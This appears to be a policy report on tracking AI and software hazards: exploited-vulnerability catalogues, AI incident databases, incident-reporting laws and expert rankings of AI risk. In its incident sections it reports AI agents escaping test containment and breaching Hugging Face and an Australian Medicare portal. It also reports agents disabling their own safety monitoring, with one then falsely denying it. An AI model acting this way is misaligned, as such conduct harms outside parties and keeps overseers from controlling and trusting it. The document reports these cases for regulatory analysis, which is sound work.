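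Figures from VulnCheck and Google suggest different trends in exploitation. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО*, a Russian-language summary of VulnCheck's report, says that published flaws rose by 45% but exploited ones by only 10%. Google counted an average of 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up 71% from 10.5 in 2025. VulnCheck's count is also much higher, at 495 exploited flaws in six months, or about 82 a month. Each company counts what its own researchers and sources can see, so figures for "observed exploitation" depend heavily on which company collects them.

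AI has also added false entries. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog investigated 55 flaws published from a single source and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws still reached the official database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10. A severity score depends on the description of a flaw, so a convincing description of a nonexistent flaw can get a high score. Such a flaw should never reach the KEV list, because nobody can exploit it.

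In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), including how to use AI for some of the work. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the request had 30 questions, with answers due by 13 October. If AI takes over the routine analysis, NIST might cover more of the flaws it now leaves unscheduled, but it would need a way to filter out invented ones.

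### CISA's new deadlines

CISA changed its own rules on 10 June 2026, with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Federal civilian agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS score. They set deadlines using four factors instead, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*:

- whether the affected system is reachable from the public internet
- whether the flaw is on the KEV list
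- whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack
- whether the attacker would gain partial or total control

The last three resemble questions in the SSVC tree. According to *BOD 26-04*, CISA publishes the answers to them for every flaw in the catalogue, so an agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. This division of labour is sensible because CISA knows more about the flaw and the agency knows more about its network.

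*美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site iThome, lists the deadlines as 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. The three-day limit applies to a KEV-listed flaw on a public system if an attacker could automate the attack or gain total control. If the benefits agency in the earlier example were federal, it would have three days after CISA listed the file-transfer flaw to patch it. It would also have to check whether attackers had already got in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

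In October 2026, CISA gave federal agencies a Thursday deadline to fix flaws that attackers were exploiting in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Two days before the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded. CISA could act without that number because evidence of exploitation was enough. NHTSA's matrix, by contrast, needs an estimate of how often a fault occurs.

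Agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines in every case, so it is too early to know whether they will. Security practitioners who welcomed the directive doubted that it would be carried out well. Denis Calderone, of the security firm Suzu Labs, asked who would ensure that agencies did real assessments instead of ticking boxes, especially after deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff. CISA also ended its weekly bulletin of new flaws on 28 September, according to *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026).

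### Why ranking by exploitation works for software

Software attacks often leave traces, such as log entries or sensor alerts, and security companies watch thousands of networks for them. Every flaw has a CVE number, so reports of the same flaw from different companies can be matched. Attackers also reuse their methods, so an attack on one server is a good reason to patch the others. FIRST can check its predictions against thousands of exploited flaws.

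Regulators can also use the records to decide what to write standards for. Of the flaws VulnCheck recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026, 163 were in content management systems, the programs that people use to build and edit websites. That was a third of the total, and more than twice as many as in the next category, devices at the edge of a network. A standard for website add-ons might therefore prevent more attacks than one for operating systems, which accounted for 44 of the flaws. But regulators would have to adjust the counts for how many people use each product and how much harm the attacks did.

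KEV lists only flaws that attackers have already used, so it can't protect the first victim. This matters much more if the first attack could kill many people than if it hits one of thousands of similar servers and the others can be patched in time. For a hazard that deadly, an agency would need to ask questions that don't depend on past attacks, such as how much skill an attacker needs and how much damage a successful attack would do.

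Some AI hazards are ordinary software flaws and already fit the system. Google counted more than 1,500 AI-related flaws published in 2026, over half of them in programs that coordinate AI agents, and attackers had used only a handful. But the CVE catalogue has no natural place for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, and people who misuse a chatbot may leave no trace visible to their victims. If a fraudster uses one to write convincing letters to pensioners, the evidence that AI was involved is probably in the chatbot company's records. A regulator that wanted a KEV list for AI misuse would need reports from those companies, and common definitions to tell when two companies were describing the same method.

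## AI incident databases and mandatory reports

There is no shared catalogue of harm done by AI like the one software security teams have for flaws. A non-profit, an international organisation and a university project each run a database, but they differ on what counts as an incident. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require reports of only the most serious cases.

### Three collections

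Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in 2018 as a spreadsheet, and the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. An incident must be a specific event, and the harm must be unlikely to have happened in the same way without the AI.

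Editors leave out model errors that never get beyond testing. They count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. They would include a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects its own fault and shuts down. The database therefore can't show how often built-in safeguards prevent accidents.

The OECD uses software to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and picks out events that involve AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm; and unrelated events. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,533 entries on 1 December 2026, up from about 18,935 three weeks earlier, an increase of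 about 28 a day.

The third collection, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, uses a language model to classify records from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity, as the initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. The collection contains no incidents of its own, so its charts can't independently confirm trends in the database.

| Collection | Who adds entries | What it counts | Total |
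|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public submits documents and editors decide | Alleged harms and near harms, normally one record per event | 6,173 documents by May 2026, with incident numbers now past 1,700 |
| OECD monitor | Software, from news articles | Harms, and events that could plausibly lead to harm | About 19,533 |
| MIT tracker | A language model classifies AI Incident Database records | The same incidents, by cause and severity | 1,600 |

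The OECD's total is higher partly because it includes hazards as well as harms. Of the first 17 entries on its page for 1 December, six were hazards, including a warning from Denmark's central bank and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Nobody had been hurt in any of the six. Regulators can use hazard entries to see what people are worried about, but adding them to the harms makes the total hard to interpret.

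### One breach, five entries

In July 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The OECD monitor has five entries on this:

- 23 July: *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation*, about a bill that would let the US government shut down dangerous models
- 25 July: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, about the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July
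- 28 July: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*, which mentions one other victim
- 28 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, which mentions four other platforms
- 31 July: *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, about OpenAI's wider internal investigation

The software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as separate events. It also writes each summary when it creates the entry, which may be why the two entries from 28 July give different numbers of victims.

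The AI Incident Database's rules attach later articles, lawsuits and investigations to the original incident, so the breach would normally count once. But editors may create a separate record for a victim if its case is useful on its own. The breach affected Hugging Face and four other platforms, so editors could justify any count from one to six. The MIT tracker would use the same count.

Databases also differ on whether tests count as incidents. In December, the OECD monitor listed as an incident a British exercise in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. The same entry covers a real attack on Canadian government networks, which also has its own entry. Editors at the AI Incident Database would normally leave out the exercise, because it affected nobody outside the test.

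### Biases in the counts

All three collections depend on somebody publishing a story. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. Harm inside private organisations or in routine administration, such as a wrongly rejected benefit claim, is less likely to appear.

Editors can correct for this, but their corrections distort the count in another way. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, and those 15 include 14 of the 25 records of political influence operations. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election prompted a search back through local news. In the previous quarter, Atherton had concentrated on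 south-eastern European and Balkan sources. These searches found real incidents that international media had missed, but a rise from one quarter to the next may therefore reflect where an editor searched.

The long-term trend is also hard to read. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had passed the 2024 total. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, found that incidents had stayed stable as a share of all AI news events. Journalists were writing more about AI in general, so they may simply have been noticing more incidents. Dividing by news coverage corrects for some of this, but it doesn't account for how much people use AI.

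The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts stories into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others shrink or fluctuate. Coverage of a theme can shrink because the harm has stopped or because journalists no longer find it newsworthy.

The other big gap is severity, because a count gives every record equal weight. The AI Incident Database has one record for an AI system that skipped and misread graduates' names at an Arizona college ceremony, one for an AI targeting system reportedly involved in a deadly strike on an Iranian primary school, and one that covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom automated moderation wrongly banned.

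The MIT team tries to fix this by rating severity, but people don't agree on the ratings. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each rated the same ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the pair's final, agreed ratings at least as closely as the two had first matched each other, but that initial agreement was low. Ten incidents is a small sample, and the reviewers had only the documents in the database, which often leave out how badly people were hurt. An agency that put these incidents into a risk matrix like NHTSA's would have trouble choosing the row for severity, as well as the column.

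### What a regulator can learn from them

The databases can show that a kind of harm exists and how it came about. For example, a delivery robot from Serve Robotics crashed into a Chicago bus shelter on 22 March 2026, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, crashed into another shelter in the city. An agency could reasonably suspect that the problem extends beyond one maker and consider a glass-detection test.

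Without the number of deliveries, the agency couldn't calculate how often robots hit bus shelters or compare Serve with Coco. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against using incident counts in this way. The counts are also incomplete. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a talk at a US government workshop in May 2026, Neil Thompson of MIT said that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported.

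A regulator may still be able to tell whether the rate of harm is rising or falling without knowing the exact rate. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) describes a method that compares the direction of change in harm with the direction of change in use. If deliveries have clearly tripled and crashes have stayed flat, delivery robots are probably getting safer per trip. This works only if reporting has stayed about as complete as before, which is a big assumption for a new product.

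### The reporting laws

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, because companies would have to disclose events that never reach a newspaper. China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content since 2023. The main laws elsewhere are newer:

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers, to the European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; the accompanying code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
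| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for those systems.

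No official figures on what companies have reported seem to be available yet. California's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027, and New York's law hasn't taken effect. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish the reports it receives.

The laws also set a high threshold. In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California defines a catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm. That breach would fall well below both of California's figures.

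Gomez and colleagues also object that most of the duties apply only after harm has occurred. A developer can see that its model has helped somebody with a weapon, but it usually can't see what the person does next. They point to the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox immediately. They find only one trigger like this in California's law, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

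Another weakness is that the laws treat each incident separately. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but no single image would come near the laws' thresholds. EU financial rules handle a similar problem by requiring banks to add together computer failures with the same root cause, and an AI law could do the same.

Gomez and colleagues tested their alternative, an eight-step procedure, on ten cases. It flagged five for international action and two for an alert, and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. So even a procedure designed to catch near misses can discard a case that many people would want an agency to know about.

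### The NIST workshop and the case for starting with security

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 to inform future guidelines. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) reports that NIST staff proposed dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as theft of a model, and harm from misuse or malfunction, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions. NIST plans to update its existing cybersecurity guidance for the first category. For the second, it plans new recommendations focused on harm, particularly to national security and public safety, so biased hiring software may not get much attention.

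Published recommendations differ on how much to demand from companies. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposed a mandatory repository overseen by the federal government, with an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warned against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. The forum represents leading AI developers, who would have to meet those deadlines. One possible compromise is the approach in NHTSA's crash-reporting order, under which companies file within days and send updates as they learn more.

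*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) recommends that governments start by collecting data on security incidents. It argues that companies avoid recording harms because injured people could use the records to sue them, and that governments find it politically difficult to collect data that would increase powerful companies' liability. Security data is easier to collect because companies and agencies have shared information about software flaws for decades. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June, would define the kinds of AI incident and start with voluntary reporting.

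This advice is practical, but it could bias an agency's priorities. If it collects only security reports for five years, its files will make security look like the main AI hazard. A government that began with attacks on AI systems could also miss some of the most serious events of 2026. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had an ordinary security breach, but nobody had attacked OpenAI's system, so the event seems to count as a malfunction under NIST's working definitions.

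Reporting systems that work well in other industries are usually narrower than a single national database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that few systems both help an industry learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer information. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for pilots, technicians, air traffic controllers and others. An AI regulator could similarly run a confidential channel for engineers alongside a mandatory one for companies.

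### The 2026 disclosures

The incidents of 2026 show how slowly information can spread without an effective reporting system. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most therefore took about three months or more to become public.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. According to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page, it opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but no personal Medicare information is known to have been accessed. OpenAI notified the government, which learned of the breach only in September, at least ten weeks later, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after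 OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The database's *Services Australia* page lists the breach as one incident with six documents attached.

The new laws probably would not have helped much. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. Officials in Sacramento, Brussels or New York would receive the reports, but these laws do not require them to warn the Australian government. Because nobody was hurt, OpenAI might not have had to report the breach.

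Discovery was slow in other cases too. SBS reported in *'Literally terrifying'* that OpenAI took days to notice the attack on Hugging Face, and later said that its models were responsible. In a case involving a German wiki, two outside researchers searching the open web found two months of activity by an OpenAI agent. OpenAI's own monitoring had missed it, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*. A duty to report known incidents is of little use when the company hasn't detected them.

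One of OpenAI's disclosures may come closer to California's threshold. On 20 October, the company said that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases after treating routine instructions as permission, and that one had then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). This resembles the deception trigger in California's law. Meeting the legal test would depend on how much the episode increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI said that the behaviour might be benign over-persistence.

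Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its models entered real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. A separate incident came to light through UK government testers, so Anthropic's four disclosures did not cover every incident involving its models.

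By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Several of the year's most serious incidents began in this kind of testing, but some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts it beyond the Commission's reach.

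These disclosures are valuable, but they can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI chose which 19 cases to publish, and nobody outside the company knows how many tasks its agents carried out. A competitor that published nothing might have had more incidents. An agency that treated the longest list as the worst record would also discourage companies from publishing.

### Is there still barely any data?

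There are now thousands of reports of harm from AI. Regulators have enough cases of fraud with cloned voices, fake sexual images and invented legal citations to describe these problems and start work on a standard. Few severe harms have a known rate yet, and robotaxi injuries are the clearest example of one that does.

AI companies hold some of the missing figures. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models and found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000, though the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Both figures have a denominator, which the public databases lack. But they measure warning signs and don't show whether the chatbot caused or worsened anyone's condition. They also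 can't be compared, because the two companies define their categories differently.

Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harms the way banks treat fraud. Companies would agree on common categories and report the rate regularly, and a regulator would step in when the rate changed abnormally. If ChatGPT's figure rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, more than 200,000 additional people would show these signs each week, possibly without any new entry in an incident database.

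## The 2026 expert ranking of 24 AI risks

Incident reports can't help an agency rank a harm that hasn't happened yet, such as an epidemic started with an AI model's help. The agency can instead use *expert elicitation*, a structured way of getting probabilities or ratings from specialists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The core team works at MIT and the University of Queensland, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study.

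### How the panel worked

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing what the others think. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. In September 2025, the panellists gave their first ratings, with optional reasons. In October and November, they saw the others' answers and anonymous comments and could change their own answers. Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds.

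The 24 categories come from an MIT database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 published lists. They include toxic content, fraud, loss of privacy, job losses, and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Most are hazards, although the study calls them risks.

The question, as MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* records it, was how likely each level of harm was to occur from a given risk between 2025 and 2030. Panellists divided 100 points among five levels. The scale covers ten types of harm, three of which are shown here:

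| Level | People hurt | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
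| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Panellists answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* ranks the risks by mean severity. Each severity level has a number, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, and the mean is the sum of each number multiplied by its probability. In the paper's example, probabilities of 20% for negligible, 30% for minor, 30% for substantial, 15% for severe and 5% for catastrophic give a mean of 2.55.

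Two experts can have the same mean score but expect very different losses. An expert who is certain of substantial harm produces a mean of 3, and so does one who splits the points evenly between negligible and catastrophic harm. The first expert's expected loss is at most $100 million, while the second's is at least $50 billion. An agency should therefore look at the chance of catastrophe as well as the mean.

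### The top five

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations | Experts rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 80 |
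| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" are an AI system's abilities to do things such as deceive people, design weapons or copy itself. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or countries race each other and release unsafe systems. The top five risks have such similar mean severities that their order is not very informative.

The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different group of similar experts. They don't allow for a mistake that the whole group shares.

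Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, the mean severity rating of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but the panel still gave all 24 at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Neither of the last two was in the original top five, so the panel seems to think modest measures would do relatively little about them. But only 34 people rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk.

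The panel's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half with mitigations. A large drop could mean that rules would work especially well, or that a risk with a high starting figure had further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say they can't tell which. They deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so one panellist may have imagined compulsory safety tests and another a voluntary code.

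### Adding up the percentages

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities of individual risks into an overall chance of catastrophe, because they never asked about the combined chance and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. MIT Sloan also says in its press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), that people shouldn't combine the figures.

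The categories overlap. If a company rushed out an unsafe model to beat a rival, and a terrorist group used it to make a virus that killed two million people, that one event would count as a catastrophe under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, and arguably under governance failure too. Given the panel's answers, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5% to 100%. It could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk, if all the risks led to the same few events, and as high as 100% if the catastrophes never coincided.

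Overlap between risks also affects how an agency should use the ranking. For example, a test of whether a model helps people make pathogens would address both dangerous capabilities and weapons, which the ranking lists separately.

### What counts as a catastrophe

If a risk could cause several types of harm, panellists had to use the highest severity level any of them reached. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic in ten ways, which were far from equally severe. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million or more. At $10 million each, a million deaths are equivalent to a $10 trillion loss, 100 times the scale's threshold for catastrophic financial loss. Global democratic collapse has no obvious monetary value, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that it might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

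Ordinary crime could also reach the financial threshold. The team first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. The change left no level for a loss of $50 billion. Two published comments, on cyberattacks and on scams, treat $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because it adds up to $100 billion over five years. Both argue that losses already exceed that amount.

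A panellist who reads the question this way could put the chance of a catastrophe from scams close to 100%, while another, thinking of a single disaster, might say 2%. Their average would be about 51%, which does not reflect either panellist's view.

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite guidelines for dams. Neil Thompson, a senior member of the team, makes a similar comparison with nuclear power and aviation in the press release. But dam engineers apply their limits to estimates of how often dams fail, and they can partly check those estimates against records. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. The comparison with dams is therefore weak, although a regulator could still reasonably worry about a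 risk even if its true probability were a tenth of the panel's estimate.

### Who answered

The team invited 826 people from its own database or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) took part. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer for a survey about its dangers. Panellists rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise. Someone who studies AI and bioweapons may have chosen the subject because it seemed alarming, and people who found the risk unconvincing may have studied something else.

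The panelists came from a good range of employers, including universities (45%), government (5%) and leading AI companies (4%). But 79% were from Europe or North America, and 68% were men.

### Top concerns and severity ranks

The team also asked all 272 panellists to choose up to three risks that concerned them most, regardless of expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth, at 21.6%.

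Overreliance on AI came 8th on this list but 20th by severity. It covers people who trust a chatbot in a medical emergency or become emotionally dependent on one. Part of the difference may come from who voted, since people outside a field may react to what they have read in the news. The severity scale probably matters too, because its ten types of harm don't include loneliness, dependence or loss of skill. A panellist who expected millions of people to become slightly worse at making decisions would have had trouble recording that.

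The scale also has no column for the welfare of AI systems. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their charts and warned readers not to take its low rating to mean it is unimportant. An agency responsible for consumer protection or mental health should be equally careful with the rating for overreliance.

### Forecasting tournaments

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate near-term predictions. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 0.01% to 0.35% for tournament estimates, and the upper figure presumably comes from the experts. Their own panel's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about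 2,000 times the lowest tournament estimate.

Participants answering the same tournament question differed by a factor of 35, so who answers clearly makes a large difference. The remaining factor of about 60, between 0.35% and 21.5%, has several causes, which nobody has separated. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the Delphi panel's threshold was one million deaths or a $100 billion loss, even with no deaths. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of forecasts on public platforms, citing a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This suggests that the difference in definitions accounts for much of the remaining gap.

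How the teams collected and combined the answers probably matters too. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might give each level 20, which implies a 20% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also report means, whereas the tournament's main results are medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the mean is 9.9% and the median is 1%. Saeri's team has published its data, so an agency could calculate the medians.

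Talking doesn't seem to close the gap between groups. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes another Forecasting Research Institute project, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent dozens of hours on each other's arguments. The worried group, all experts, predicted a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, predicted 0.12%. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds, but one of the best would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

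The superforecasters' record gives little reason to favour their estimates over the experts'. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked both groups' forecasts on the 38 tournament questions that had been settled. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

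The participants' accuracy on near-term questions was unrelated to how much long-term risk they expected.

The tournament figures also date from 2022, before ChatGPT, and superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress than experts on at least one question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the separate questions the institute has begun asking about mass deaths, smaller AI disasters, cybercrime losses and authoritarian backsliding. Separate questions are clearer than one combined scale, because fraud losses can't count toward the threshold for mass deaths.

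### Weighting experts by accuracy

A plain average weights every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits his 1991 work with formalising this approach.

The analyst picks questions whose answers are known, or soon will be, but which the experts can't look up. For a study of AI and cybercrime, one could be how many flaws CISA will add to its list of exploited flaws next quarter. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. In the expert's view, the answer should have a 5% chance of being below the low estimate, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the high one. Over many questions, the answers should fall into the four bands marked off by these estimates in proportions of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

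The *calibration* score measures how well they do. If *s* is the share of answers that fell into a band, *p* is the expected share and *N* is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

2*N* × the sum over the four bands of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

and looks up the result in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. This gives the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score, for *information*, rewards narrow ranges, because an expert who says "between zero and a billion" is rarely wrong but not much use. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration is too low gets no weight at all.

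Suppose three experts answer ten test questions and then estimate the chance that criminals will use an AI agent to shut down a hospital network next year. The information scores are invented, and the analyst drops anyone with a calibration score below 0.05.

| Expert | Answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 59% | 2% |
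| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 41% | 5% |
| C | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0 | 40% |

Half of the true answers fell outside C's ranges, when only about one in ten should have, so C is far too confident. The plain average of the three estimates is 15.7%, while the weighted average is 0.59 × 2% + 0.41 × 5%, or 3.2%.

Cooke's method works only if experts who do well on the test questions also do well on the real one. That is plausible for predicting next year's attacks on hospitals, since the test questions could be about last year's attacks. It is less plausible for a catastrophe that kills a million people, because accuracy on near-term questions in the tournament didn't help identify whose long-term views to trust. If an agency applied Cooke's weights to the Delphi panel's catastrophe figures, it would get a number that looks more precise but have little reason to believe it.

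### How agencies have used experts

The EPA has used expert elicitation for much narrower questions than those in the Delphi study. In 2006, it published the results of interviews with 12 specialists on how much a small cut in fine-particle air pollution would reduce deaths. The agency already had large studies of this effect, but their margins of error accounted only for chance, not for other sources of uncertainty such as errors in measuring people's exposure. The specialists' answers showed more uncertainty than the EPA had been reporting. The agency used them in its cost-benefit analysis of a new air-quality standard and showed the results for each expert separately.

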